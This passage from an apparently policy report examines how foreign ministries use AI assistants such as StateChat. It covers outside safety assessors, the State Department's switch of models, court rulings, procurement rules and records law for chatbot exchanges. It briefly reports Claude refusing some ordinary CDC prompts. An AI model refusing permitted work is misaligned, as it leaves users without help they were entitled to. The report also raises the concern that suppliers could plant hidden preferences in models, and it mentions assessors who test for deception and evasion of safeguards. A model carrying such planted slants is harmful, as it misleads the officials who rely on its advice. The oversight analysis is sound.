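Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. In return, Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research also has the right to explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in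 September.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes another critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. The limited access is a serious problem for detecting planted preferences, because an employee who had heard of an unusual request from a government might mention it to a colleague but would be less likely to raise it in an interview that OpenAI had approved in advance.

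Delay in publishing findings is another drawback. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before publication. This is sensible when publication would help an attacker, but a ministry could meanwhile keep using a slanted model without knowing that anyone had found a fault.

Some of these arrangements involve less financial conflict of interest than ordinary auditing, where the audited company usually pays the auditor. Anthropic does not pay METR, which according to IT之家 accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens for its research, and an evaluator that lost such access would struggle to do its job.

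Larger firms have other conflicts of interest. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so one part of the firm could assess a model that another part was installing for a ministry. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

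All of this access depends on the companies' consent. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body it had previously worked with, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. If a company can refuse a government that has its own testing institute, a small foreign ministry has little chance of arranging an inspection by itself.

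Even a thorough assessment by one of these groups might not answer a foreign ministry's question. Their published tasks cover topics such as deception, evasion of safeguards and the speed of AI research, and none mentions advice about other countries. Apollo Research looks for models that work against their developers' intentions, but a preference that the developer planted would match those intentions. Much of the work at OpenAI concerns models in training or internal use, while StateChat reportedly runs on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Assessors at a supplier also don't see the ministry's own instructions and archives, where the page about the consulate may have gone missing.

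## Which rules and contracts bind a ministry and its AI supplier?

StateChat changed models in the first week of March 2026 because President Trump had ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, not because of the quality of its analysis. Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* quotes a State Department memo seen by Reuters: "For now, StateChat will use GPT4.1 from OpenAI." According to Briefly, GPT-4.1 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, and staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them to another model.

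The order arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's existing terms already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, so the dispute was not about the kind of work a desk officer does. State Department staff were nevertheless told in an internal message, on the president's instructions, "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

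### What the switch changed

Claude's training data ran to June 2025 and GPT-4.1's only to May 2024, according to Briefly. In one week, the training data behind the ministry's model went from about nine months out of date to about 22. Data that ends in May 2024 doesn't cover the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria that December. Retrieval can supply such facts if the search finds the right cables, but it helps less when the officer doesn't know that something is missing. If the neighbour in the attaché case had closed a consulate in the autumn of 2024, press reports of the closure might have been in Claude's training data but could not have been in GPT-4.1's.

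A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that Claude was no longer available anywhere on the department's generative AI platform, not just in StateChat. According to the online version of the State Department playbook, the platform has supported more than 120 other projects, including crisis management tools. The number that used Claude is not public.

Any measurement of Claude's leanings stopped describing StateChat that week. The department's main evidence of success has the same problem. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) describes a survey in which 90 percent of regular users reported saving time. The survey had 2,706 usable responses, and the department warned against drawing statistical inferences from it because staff chose whether to take part. It closed on 26 September 2025, three days before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5,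 the model that the department removed in March. Respondents therefore could not have been judging that model, and they may not have been judging its replacement either.

A week is enough time to test two models on a few thousand multiple-choice questions if the questions already exist. In its data and AI strategy, the department promised an AI risk registry and automated evaluations, MeriTalk reported. This would have been a good time to use them, but the department has not said whether it did.

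A ministry has to be able to change suppliers, and an elected government may have political reasons for doing so. Suppliers also retire models on their own timetables. But the government's lawyers went further and argued in court that the agencies had merely done "internal IT housekeeping". That description would fit a change of payroll software. But when an assistant recommends options and predicts how other governments will react, a new model can change the advice all its users get at once, so somebody should have to say what changed.

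### Two courts and the question of trust

On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the president's order. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, then restored Anthropic's products to its platform, according to GSA (2026). On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She found that eight civilian agencies, including the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Claude on the president's order. But her ruling still allowed them to choose another supplier lawfully.

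An appeals court in Washington ruled differently on a separate measure under another statute. On 25 September, it decided 2–1 that the Pentagon could continue to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk and remove Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

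Both courts considered whether a government can trust a supplier not to tamper with its model. In California, the government first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It later backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude's behaviour before delivery to suit its own moral and policy views. Lin found no articulable basis for this fear. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

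The worry about secret alterations is sound, because a supplier that cannot change a model after delivery can still train a preference into it beforehand or into the next version. But the worry applies to other suppliers as well as Anthropic. If the State Department had this worry, moving to OpenAI would not have resolved it, because the department could not inspect either company. A right to test the model would have addressed it better than a judgement about which company's executives were trustworthy.

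Neither ruling specifies which model the State Department should use now. GPT-4.1 remains the last model publicly linked to StateChat, and the memo's phrase "for now" suggests that the department did not plan to keep it long. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the newer GPT-5.6 models were available to agencies in August, and *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (FedScoop, 2026) reported the same of a new Claude model in September. The administration seemed divided over Anthropic that month. *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (FedScoop, 2026) reported that the Pentagon insisted its designation stood, after the commerce secretary had indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune". A member of Congress would need to find out which model StateChat uses before asking about its leanings.

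### American rules for civilian agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets most of the rules on AI in civilian agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, keeps the post of chief AI officer and requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. It excludes AI in "national security systems", a legal category that includes classified systems and those used for intelligence or military command. StateChat handles only unclassified material, so the memorandum most likely covers it. It would not cover a classified assistant, even though officials would probably use one for the most delicate advice.

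M-25-21 applies its stricter duties only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, access to services, or health and safety. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and arrange human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these duties but must track the waivers and report them to OMB.

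Advice to expel an attaché would probably not meet the definition, which mostly concerns effects on individuals and organisations at home, and a foreign diplomat has no right to remain. The definition also mentions "strategic assets or resources", which a lawyer might stretch to cover a crisis with a neighbouring country. But the ministry could reply that the minister relied on the officer's memorandum, not the assistant's output. The more thoroughly an officer works the assistant's text into the draft, the easier this defence becomes and the harder it is for later readers to recognise that text.

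M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies' contracts for language models to include two "unbiased AI principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

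Parts of these principles would help a foreign ministry. An assistant that turned "moderate confidence" into certainty would fail the truth-seeking principle, and a secret instruction to favour one side in a dispute could breach the neutrality principle. But the word "intentionally" excludes leanings that arise by accident in training. An assistant that recommends expulsion 15 points more often when the accused country is Russia could satisfy the neutrality principle if nobody had planned it. The order behind the memorandum also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, which could lead testers to focus on domestic controversies rather than border disputes. Because the executive branch decides what counts as neutral, the principles offer little protection against a model that leans towards the executive's views.

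### Rules for classified systems and intelligence analysis

In October 2024, President Biden's administration issued separate rules for national security systems, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. These prohibit agencies from producing and circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without enough warning for readers to recognise this. The prohibition closely fits the report on the Chinese ship. The analyst could argue that the report was not based "solely" on AI output, since a person had chosen the question and the documents, but it apparently carried no warning.

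The framework also defines high-impact uses more broadly than M-25-21 does, because it includes decisions that could create significant risks to national security or international norms. A classified assistant that recommended expulsion might therefore fall under it. However, the framework is a weak safeguard because officials cannot easily establish whether it is still in force. Trump revoked the order that had called for it on his first day back in office, and three days later ordered a review of everything done under that order.

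American intelligence agencies have older standards that do not mention language models but suit them well. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations, to separate evidence from assumptions, to consider alternatives, and to explain any change from earlier judgements. It also sets probability ranges for terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 percent). Directive 206 requires analysts to cite and describe their sources so that readers can judge their quality.

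These directives bind the State Department's own intelligence bureau, which is part of the intelligence community, but not the department's desk officers when they write action memoranda. In one version of the attaché case, the desk officer deleted the security service's statement that it had only moderate confidence. This would have violated Directive 203 if an intelligence analyst had done it, but no comparable written standard applied to the desk officer. Extending the two directives to memoranda on the use of force, sanctions and expulsions would take little effort, because the rules exist and thousands of people already know how to follow them.

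Sourcing rules like Directive 206 would also need to require analysts to read the sources they cite. The directive, which dates from 2015, assumes that they do. If an AI assistant summarises a cable and the analyst cites the cable without opening it, the footnote will look correct even though the analyst never checked the source.

| Rule | Does diplomatic advice fall inside? | Who is responsible? | What must they write down? |
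|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | An unclassified assistant does, but the stricter duties probably miss ordinary advice | The agency's chief AI officer | An inventory entry; for high-impact uses, an impact assessment as well |
| M-26-04 | Yes, when an agency buys a language model, with exceptions for national security systems | The agency, through its contracts, and the supplier | A policy on acceptable use, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad answers |
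| 2024 framework | A classified assistant may, if the framework still applies | The agency's chief AI officer | A list of high-impact uses, risk assessments and waivers |
| Directive 203 | Only analysis by intelligence agencies | The head of each agency | Uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes of judgement |
| Directive 206 | Only analysis by intelligence agencies | The head of each agency | The sources and their quality |

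The State Department has filled some of these posts. Smith identifies Amy Ritualo as acting chief data and AI officer, and Nextgov/FCW identifies Erik Peterson as StateChat's product owner. They are responsible for the tool, but none of the OMB rules requires anyone to sign for the assistant's contribution to a particular recommendation.

### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A foreign ministry's general assistant is probably covered because it also drafts trade briefings and replies to letters, while one used only to analyse threats is probably exempt. Being covered changes little, however, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, which include recruitment, policing, asylum and border control, but not advice to a minister about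 another state.

The Act's rules for suppliers may be more useful. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must give anyone building on these models documentation that explains what they can and cannot do. This duty has covered new models since August 2025. A ministry that builds its own assistant could use this duty to ask about known weaknesses, although the documentation need not include tests of foreign policy advice.

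The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers public authorities' use of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence. States may choose whether to apply it to activities that protect national security, but they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The AI Act's exclusion has no such condition. Advice to freeze a foreign businessman's assets could engage the convention because it affects an individual's rights. The case for applying it to advice to expel an attaché is much weaker, and a government could invoke national security in either situation.

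In Britain, central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions with a public effect, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record names the tool's senior responsible owner and describes how the tool works, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The standard clearly covers the Foreign Office's tool for consular emails, and could also cover an assistant that helps to draft advice on expulsions. However, exemptions that broadly follow freedom of information law protect matters such as national security and international relations, so the department could withhold the most important details about such an assistant.

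All of these regimes were designed mainly with individuals in mind, such as an applicant refused a benefit or a traveller stopped at a border, who can complain and whose harm a court can identify. Poor advice about a neighbouring country may affect millions of people slightly without giving any of them a legal case, so it tends to fall outside their categories even where no exclusion applies. Diplomacy's need for secrecy and speed justifies keeping crisis advice out of a public register, but it doesn't justify exempting a ministry from testing its assistant and showing the results to a parliamentary committee in private.

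### What the supplier's contract has to do

Where the law requires so little, much depends on the contract. The most valuable term for a foreign ministry is probably one that requires the supplier to give notice before changing the model and to keep both versions available for a period, so that the ministry can test them on the same scenarios. A companion OMB memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, encourages agencies to require notice before suppliers add new AI features. Security approval is no substitute for these terms, because it concerns the protection of data and systems, not whether a model favours escalation. GPT-5.6 reached agencies through a version of ChatGPT that already had federal cloud security authorisation, according to Kelley.

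Notice from the supplier would not have helped in March, because the customer made the change. The ministry therefore has to set rules for itself as well. It could require the assistant's owner to tell users and clearing offices when a model changes and which earlier test results no longer hold.

The contract should let the ministry test the model with thousands of automated prompts, share the results with other governments and bring in outside auditors. M-26-04 sets a low minimum, much of which suppliers can meet with documents. The order behind it tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's parameters where practicable. This protects trade secrets, but an agency following the ordinary procedure will not get the access that the most thorough audits need. Price is a smaller concern. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reported that agencies will now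 pay for ChatGPT by consumption, so under such a deal every test prompt would add to the bill.

M-25-22 requires contracts to bar suppliers from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public information without the agency's consent. The arrangement for the national security version of Claude is stricter. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its monitoring system gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. This protects secrets well, but it also means that the supplier would not notice if its model kept misreporting cables, and would depend on the ministry to report the problem. How long either side must keep the exchanges depends largely on records law, which the next section covers.

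The whole dispute was over permitted uses, and both sides had a point. A private company should not be able to veto a government's lawful decisions, and defence officials cannot plan an operation if a supplier might object halfway through. But the supplier knows things about its model that the customer does not, and Anthropic said it imposed one restriction because Claude could not yet do the job reliably. The limits were also purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. For diplomatic advice, a duty to warn would be better. The supplier would have to tell the ministry if it had never tested the model on a task such as predicting retaliation. The ministry could still use the model for that task, but would be responsible for the result.

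The choice of product matters as much as the wording of the limits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals are visible, but an agency that got cautious, slightly slanted answers from the wrong version might never have complained.

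Liability is the weakest of these protections. Commercial AI contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to provide Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1, according to GSA (2025). Under a typical cap, a customer with such a deal could recover at most $1. The actual terms may be different, and governments can often negotiate better ones. But even with unlimited liability, a ministry would struggle to recover damages, because it would have to prove that the advice caused a loss and put a monetary value on it, which is difficult for losses such as the closure of a consulate.

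The ministry may not have a contract with the company that trained the model. The State Department message about cancelling everything also told staff to remove Anthropic "as a sub", which suggests Anthropic was a subcontractor to another company. In that case, the ministry's right to notice or testing depends on what the intermediary's own supplier has promised the intermediary.

### The Foreign Office and Chinese models

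Some ministries control the risk by excluding models from particular countries. On 24 November 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative member of the British Parliament, asked whether the Foreign Office used any open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download and run) from a developer based in China. The minister Uma Kumaran replied on 2 December that the Foreign Office offers staff no "Chinese-developed open-weight generative" AI models on its cloud platforms (UK Parliament, *China*, 2026).

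Spencer asked what the department uses, but Kumaran's answer covers only what it offers staff on its cloud platforms. That leaves out software running elsewhere and work that contractors do on their own systems. It is also unclear whether the answer covers a model that a British or American company has built by fine-tuning a Chinese one. The word "generative" leaves another gap, because assistants often use a separate model to find relevant documents, and that model ranks text without writing any. A Chinese ranking model could determine which cables an officer's assistant receives, and the answer would still be accurate. None of this suggests that the Foreign Office is hiding something. Ministers' written answers tend to be carefully limited, and a follow-up question could settle most of these points.

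Some evidence supports the policy, since Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China after fine-tuning. But other tests found that a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of a model's leanings. With open weights, a ministry can also inspect a model, keep one version for years and run it without sending anything to the developer, and the ban gives up that advantage. With a closed product, a ministry may not know which model it is using. The Foreign Office said in June that it had cleared Microsoft Copilot for staff, but Microsoft can run Copilot on models from more than one company, so the product's name is not enough to identify which model wrote a given paragraph.

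### The American accord

The newest American commitments apply to AI suppliers. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

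Outside auditors could help a foreign ministry if they examined who can change a model or its system prompt, and how the company would detect a change. Controls on such changes might have stopped the unauthorised edits to Grok in 2025. However, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have to begin without an agreed standard for judging those controls.

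The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline risks the administration's displeasure and bad publicity, but not a fine. The reported commitments do not include telling customers when a model changes, testing it for bias towards particular countries or giving the auditors' findings to the ministries that depend on it. Microsoft and Palantir, whose technology StateChat ran on in 2025, are not among the six companies. The commitments also do not bind government departments, which write the instructions, choose the archives and can replace the model within days, as happened in March.

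## Must officials keep their exchanges with a chatbot?

An American official who asks a chatbot about a foreign crisis may be free to delete the exchange, even if the answer shaped the advice that reached the Secretary of State. The rules described so far mostly concern whole AI systems. Whether an official must keep a single exchange depends on records law, which legislators wrote with letters, minutes and cables in mind. The United States has two such laws. The Federal Records Act covers agencies such as the State Department and the Pentagon. The Presidential Records Act covers the president, the vice president and the White House staff who advise them, including the National Security Council.

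### The National Archives memorandum

More than 3.4 million people across the US government were using AI in May 2026, according to an official cited in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). The National Archives, which regulates federal records and approves the schedules under which agencies destroy them, sent agencies its *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026) on 21 August. The memorandum introduces the Archives' longer *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The guidance starts from the position that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record.

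By statute, a federal record is recorded information, in any format, that an agency made or received under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the government did or because the information itself is valuable.

Both conditions are hard to apply to chatbots. Text stored only on a company's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, does not necessarily count as "received". It counts if somebody downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. Material can be appropriate for preservation even if no existing policy covers it, but the agency decides whether it needs the material.

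The memorandum lists six factors to help agencies decide: whether the agency used the material in official business, relied on it in decision-making, circulated it, integrated it into its systems, controlled it, or has to keep it for business or legal reasons. It does not weight the factors or specify how many must apply, though its examples are more definite. A shorter version in the introduction joins the factors with "or" while the full list uses "and", so a records officer could read them as alternatives or as parts of one overall judgement.

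| Likely a federal record | Likely not a federal record |
|---|---|
| Prompts saved in an agency system and either circulated or used for more than personal convenience | Query results on which the agency never acts |
| Outputs saved in an agency system and used for official business | Rough notes that nobody circulates or relies on in a decision |
| AI meeting summaries that circulate or serve as the official record | Meeting notes for the user's own recollection |
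| An audit trail that the agency captures for an investigation | An audit trail that merely stays in the AI system |
| Models and code written by or for the agency | Commercial software such as ChatGPT, unless the agency significantly modifies it |

For StateChat, this would probably make the department's own code a record but not the OpenAI model that produces the answers.

An audit trail is the stored log of prompts, outputs and other actions. Some products let each user switch it on or off, and an agency may also log everything its employees do. Neither kind of log is a record merely because it exists. In the memorandum's example, a security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and captures the log of that employee's AI use to investigate, which makes the log a record. Agencies need no approved schedule to dispose of material that is not a record, so if a log is kept for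 three months and an analyst's error comes to light after six, investigators will have no log to capture.

Agencies can destroy records only under an approved schedule, but they have to keep two categories only briefly. A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it as soon as the later record exists. The later record follows the schedule for documents of its kind. According to the memorandum, "the fact that AI was used is secondary," so a report written with AI follows the schedule for reports.

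The general schedule behind these two categories excludes records that the agency needs as evidence of decision-making. The memorandum leaves out this condition, which may be the most important one for foreign policy advice.

### Three exchanges about the attaché

Suppose the desk officer in the attaché case works for an American agency and first asks the assistant how the neighbour's newspapers are covering the intrusion, but uses none of the answer. The memorandum describes an almost identical case, in which an employee does some early research for a paper, changes direction and never uses or shares the results. The officer's exchange is likely not a record, and few people would want to keep it.

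The officer then asks the chatbot how the neighbour would respond to an expulsion. The officer doesn't save the answer but paraphrases its prediction in the action memorandum and sends the memorandum for clearance.

The National Archives' guidance does not clearly cover this case. The officer relied on the exchange in official business, which favours treating it as a record. But no one else saw it and no one saved it, and the guidance's examples of likely records all involve prompts and outputs saved in an agency system. Its examples of non-records do not fit either, because the agency acted on the result. The choice of tool also makes some difference. A public chatbot would leave the text on a company's servers, where the agency may never have "received" it. StateChat might store the text automatically, but storage inside an AI system is not enough to make a log a record. The agency therefore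 has to decide how to treat such exchanges, which are probably one of the most common ways a model influences advice.

Finally, the officer saves a page of options from the assistant and pastes part of it into an options paper. The paper, including the pasted text, is clearly a record. The saved exchange is likely a record too, but the agency could class it as an intermediary record and delete it once the paper exists. Deleting it would erase the prompt, the rejected options and the list of cables the assistant found.

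An archivist could defend deleting the exchange because the paper already documents the advice. But if the officer had asked four times and kept the one answer that favoured a protest, as in an earlier example, the paper would not show it. The exchange would then be evidence of how the decision was made, and the condition in the general schedule should prevent its early destruction. The memorandum gives each agency "principal responsibility" for deciding what counts as a record, so the agency whose advice might look bad makes the first judgement.

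One of the memorandum's examples supports keeping more of these exchanges. An agency may decide that staff who use AI to search for documents requested by the public must save their prompts, in case they have to explain the search to a court. The memorandum gives no comparable example for an officer who searches the same archive before recommending an expulsion.

### Are chats like rough notes?

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) make the main criticism of this approach in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*. They argue that agencies effectively shield their decision-making from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions.

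The text of the law gives them some support. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to make records that adequately document their decisions, as well as to keep them. The memorandum repeats that agencies' policies must make proper scrutiny by Congress possible. An agency that never captures the exchanges behind its advice could therefore break the law without destroying any records. In practice, however, capturing an exchange helps to turn it into a record, which brings further duties. An agency that wants less scrutiny has a reason to capture less, and outsiders would struggle to prove that anything was missing.

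There is also a good case for the memorandum. Long before chatbots, federal regulations treated drafts and rough notes as records only if their author had circulated them for official purposes and they contained unique information that helped to explain a decision. Desk officers are not expected to file their private notes. They also need somewhere to ask naive questions and try out bad arguments. If a committee might read every prompt, some officials would ask blander questions and others would use chatbots on their own phones, leaving the government with no log.

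Keeping every exchange would also make records requests slow to review, though storage would be easy. Since June 2024, agencies have had to manage and preserve new federal records in digital form (Baron and Wilczek 2026). If 3.4 million users each sent five prompts on 250 working days, they would produce 4.25 billion exchanges a year. At 5 kilobytes each, these would take up about 21 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. But if somebody requested 10,000 exchanges and an official needed two minutes to check each for secrets and personal details, the review would take more than 330 hours. A complete log of what diplomats ask would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

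But the comparison with rough notes works better for prompts than for answers. Notes record the officer's own thoughts, which the officer can explain later, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from elsewhere and may change if the question is asked again. The answer is closer to a consultant's written advice, which an agency would normally expect to find in the file if an officer had relied on it. The memorandum does not distinguish between prompts and answers. Instead of keeping everything or almost nothing, a ministry could save only the exchanges behind advice on serious matters.

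A dispute over White House email offers a partial precedent. Officials argued that they could delete the electronic version of a message once they had printed it. In 1993 an appeals court in Washington disagreed, because a printout could omit who had received the message and when. An options paper similarly omits the prompt. The comparison is limited because the emails passed between officials, whereas the officer's exchange was with a chatbot.

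Some American states have stricter rules than the federal government. In North Carolina, retention requirements cover records of prompts as well as the text that AI generates, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Officials there generally cannot destroy a public record unless a retention schedule allows it. A schedule can set a short period, so they do not necessarily have to keep every prompt for years, but the decision does not depend on whether the user found the answer useful.

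### The president's chats

The National Archives' memorandum does not govern Trump's conversation with Grok about Venezuela, because the president falls under the Presidential Records Act. Raskin and Garcia claim in their letter of 28 October 2026 that any prompts the president, his staff and his advisers submit to chatbots in the course of their duties, and the answers they receive, "are the sole property of the United States". The letter from the House Judiciary Committee Democrats names Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

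Their reading of the Act is persuasive. It covers documentary material that the president or the president's staff create or receive in activities that relate to or affect official duties. Unlike the Federal Records Act, it does not also require that the material was preserved or ought to be. A question about how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture clearly relates to the president's duties. Questions about Trump's legacy are less clear cases, because the Act exempts purely private material.

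Applying the Act to the Oval Office meeting is harder. Nobody has established whose account or device Trump used. If it was Musk's, the president still received the answer, but the government may never have had a copy. The Act requires White House staff who use unofficial messaging accounts to forward official messages within 20 days. It defines such messaging as communication between individuals, so a lawyer could argue that the rule does not cover a chatbot.

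The White House says it preserves all records required by law, but the administration disputes what the law requires. In April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, concluded that the Act is unconstitutional because it exceeds Congress's power. According to CBS News, the office said Trump therefore did not need to comply. On that view, the White House's statement could be true even if nobody kept any of the chats.

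The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight went to court to have the records preserved. According to KTVZ, White House policy at that stage required staff to save messages that were the only record of official decision-making or government action, or that contained unique information. The Justice Department argued that this policy was consistent with the Act, so the historians faced no imminent harm. Applied to chatbot exchanges, the policy has the same weakness as the rule on intermediary records, because staff could decide that a later memorandum already contained everything that mattered and delete the conversation that led to it.

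In May, Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to keep preserving records as the Act requires. The order, which took effect on 26 May, covers the chief of staff, the National Security Council and other employees of the Executive Office of the President, but not Trump or Vice President JD Vance. It would require an adviser who asked Claude about Venezuela to keep the exchange, but not a president who asked the same question.

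The government appealed. The American Historical Association, a party to the case, says the government's sole argument is that the entire Act is unconstitutional. That argument is difficult to make because the Supreme Court upheld a law in 1977 that took Richard Nixon's papers into public custody. However, that law applied only to Nixon, who had resigned, while the 1978 Act applies to all presidents. The Washington Litigation Group's *Brief for Former Senior National Security Officials as Amici Curiae* (2026) supports the historians.

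At the hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed the government's lawyer to identify some limit on a president's authority over work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Judges' questions don't reliably predict a ruling, and the court had apparently not issued one by early December. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) suggests that the case could end up at the Supreme Court. Most lower-court proceedings are on hold in the meantime, but Dollard and Abufarha (2026) note in *American Historical Association v. Trump* that the pause does not cover the order or its enforcement.

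No public account shows that Raskin and Garcia received the briefing they wanted by 11 November. By then, the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and were sending officials many other demands to preserve evidence. On 18 November the White House counsel, William Scharf, replied that officials did not have to honour these requests because the Democrats would not hold power until January. Gooding's *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats’ Demands for Trump Circle Oversight* quotes Scharf's claim that their purpose was "to harass and aggrandize". The reported passages of his reply don't mention chatbots.

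Scharf's argument about power will no longer apply in January, when committees under Democratic control can issue subpoenas. But those subpoenas can obtain only records that still exist. A duty to preserve records does not depend on which party asks for them, so the reply avoids the question of whether anyone has saved the Grok conversation.

### Disclosure and the Kyle prompts

Even if an agency keeps an exchange, the public may not get to read it. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal documents from their deliberations before a decision. The exemption exists so that officials can give frank advice, and a prompt such as "Should we expel the attaché?" fits that purpose well.

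The chatbot's answer is harder to classify. The exemption covers communications within or between agencies. The Supreme Court refused in 2001 to extend it to outsiders pursuing their own interests, though lower courts have often protected advice from consultants an agency hired. An agency could argue that StateChat's output is a rough draft made with its own software. That argument would be weaker for a public chatbot whose owner can change its instructions and may have a stake in the policy. Even where the exemption applies, agencies generally must release facts they can separate from the deliberation, so a summary of foreign newspapers would be easier to obtain than a recommendation.

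An agency may delete a chatbot log that is not a federal record, but while the log exists, the agency may still have to disclose it. For freedom of information requests, courts ask mainly whether an agency created or obtained a document and controls it. A stored log might meet that test even if the agency had no duty to keep it. According to Qflow's *NARA Says AI Use Doesn't Automatically Create Federal Records*, a vendor's blog post, an agency may also have to produce a prompt in a lawsuit even if the prompt is not a record.

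The law gives requesters little help once records have left an agency. In 1980 the Supreme Court considered requests for notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls as Secretary of State. Kissinger had moved the notes to the Library of Congress, and the Court held that the State Department could not be "withholding" documents it no longer had.

The best-known release of a politician's prompts came in March 2025, when New Scientist used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His department first refused because Kyle's history mixed personal and official use, then released the official part after the magazine narrowed its request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. The department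 said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials.

British law made this release easier in one respect, because it covers any recorded information that a public authority holds. It can also cover official information in a minister's private account. A department therefore cannot refuse to release a conversation merely because it took place on a company's website.

The prompts were also harmless, so their release is weak evidence of how a foreign ministry would respond. If a foreign secretary asked ChatGPT whether to expel an attaché, the department could invoke exemptions for international relations and for the formulation of policy. Both require weighing the public interest in disclosure, which the department would initially do itself. Central government departments may also refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat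 as 24 hours of work. A search for all AI-assisted advice on one country could easily exceed that limit in a department like the Ministry of Defence, which does not centrally track AI use in policy documents.

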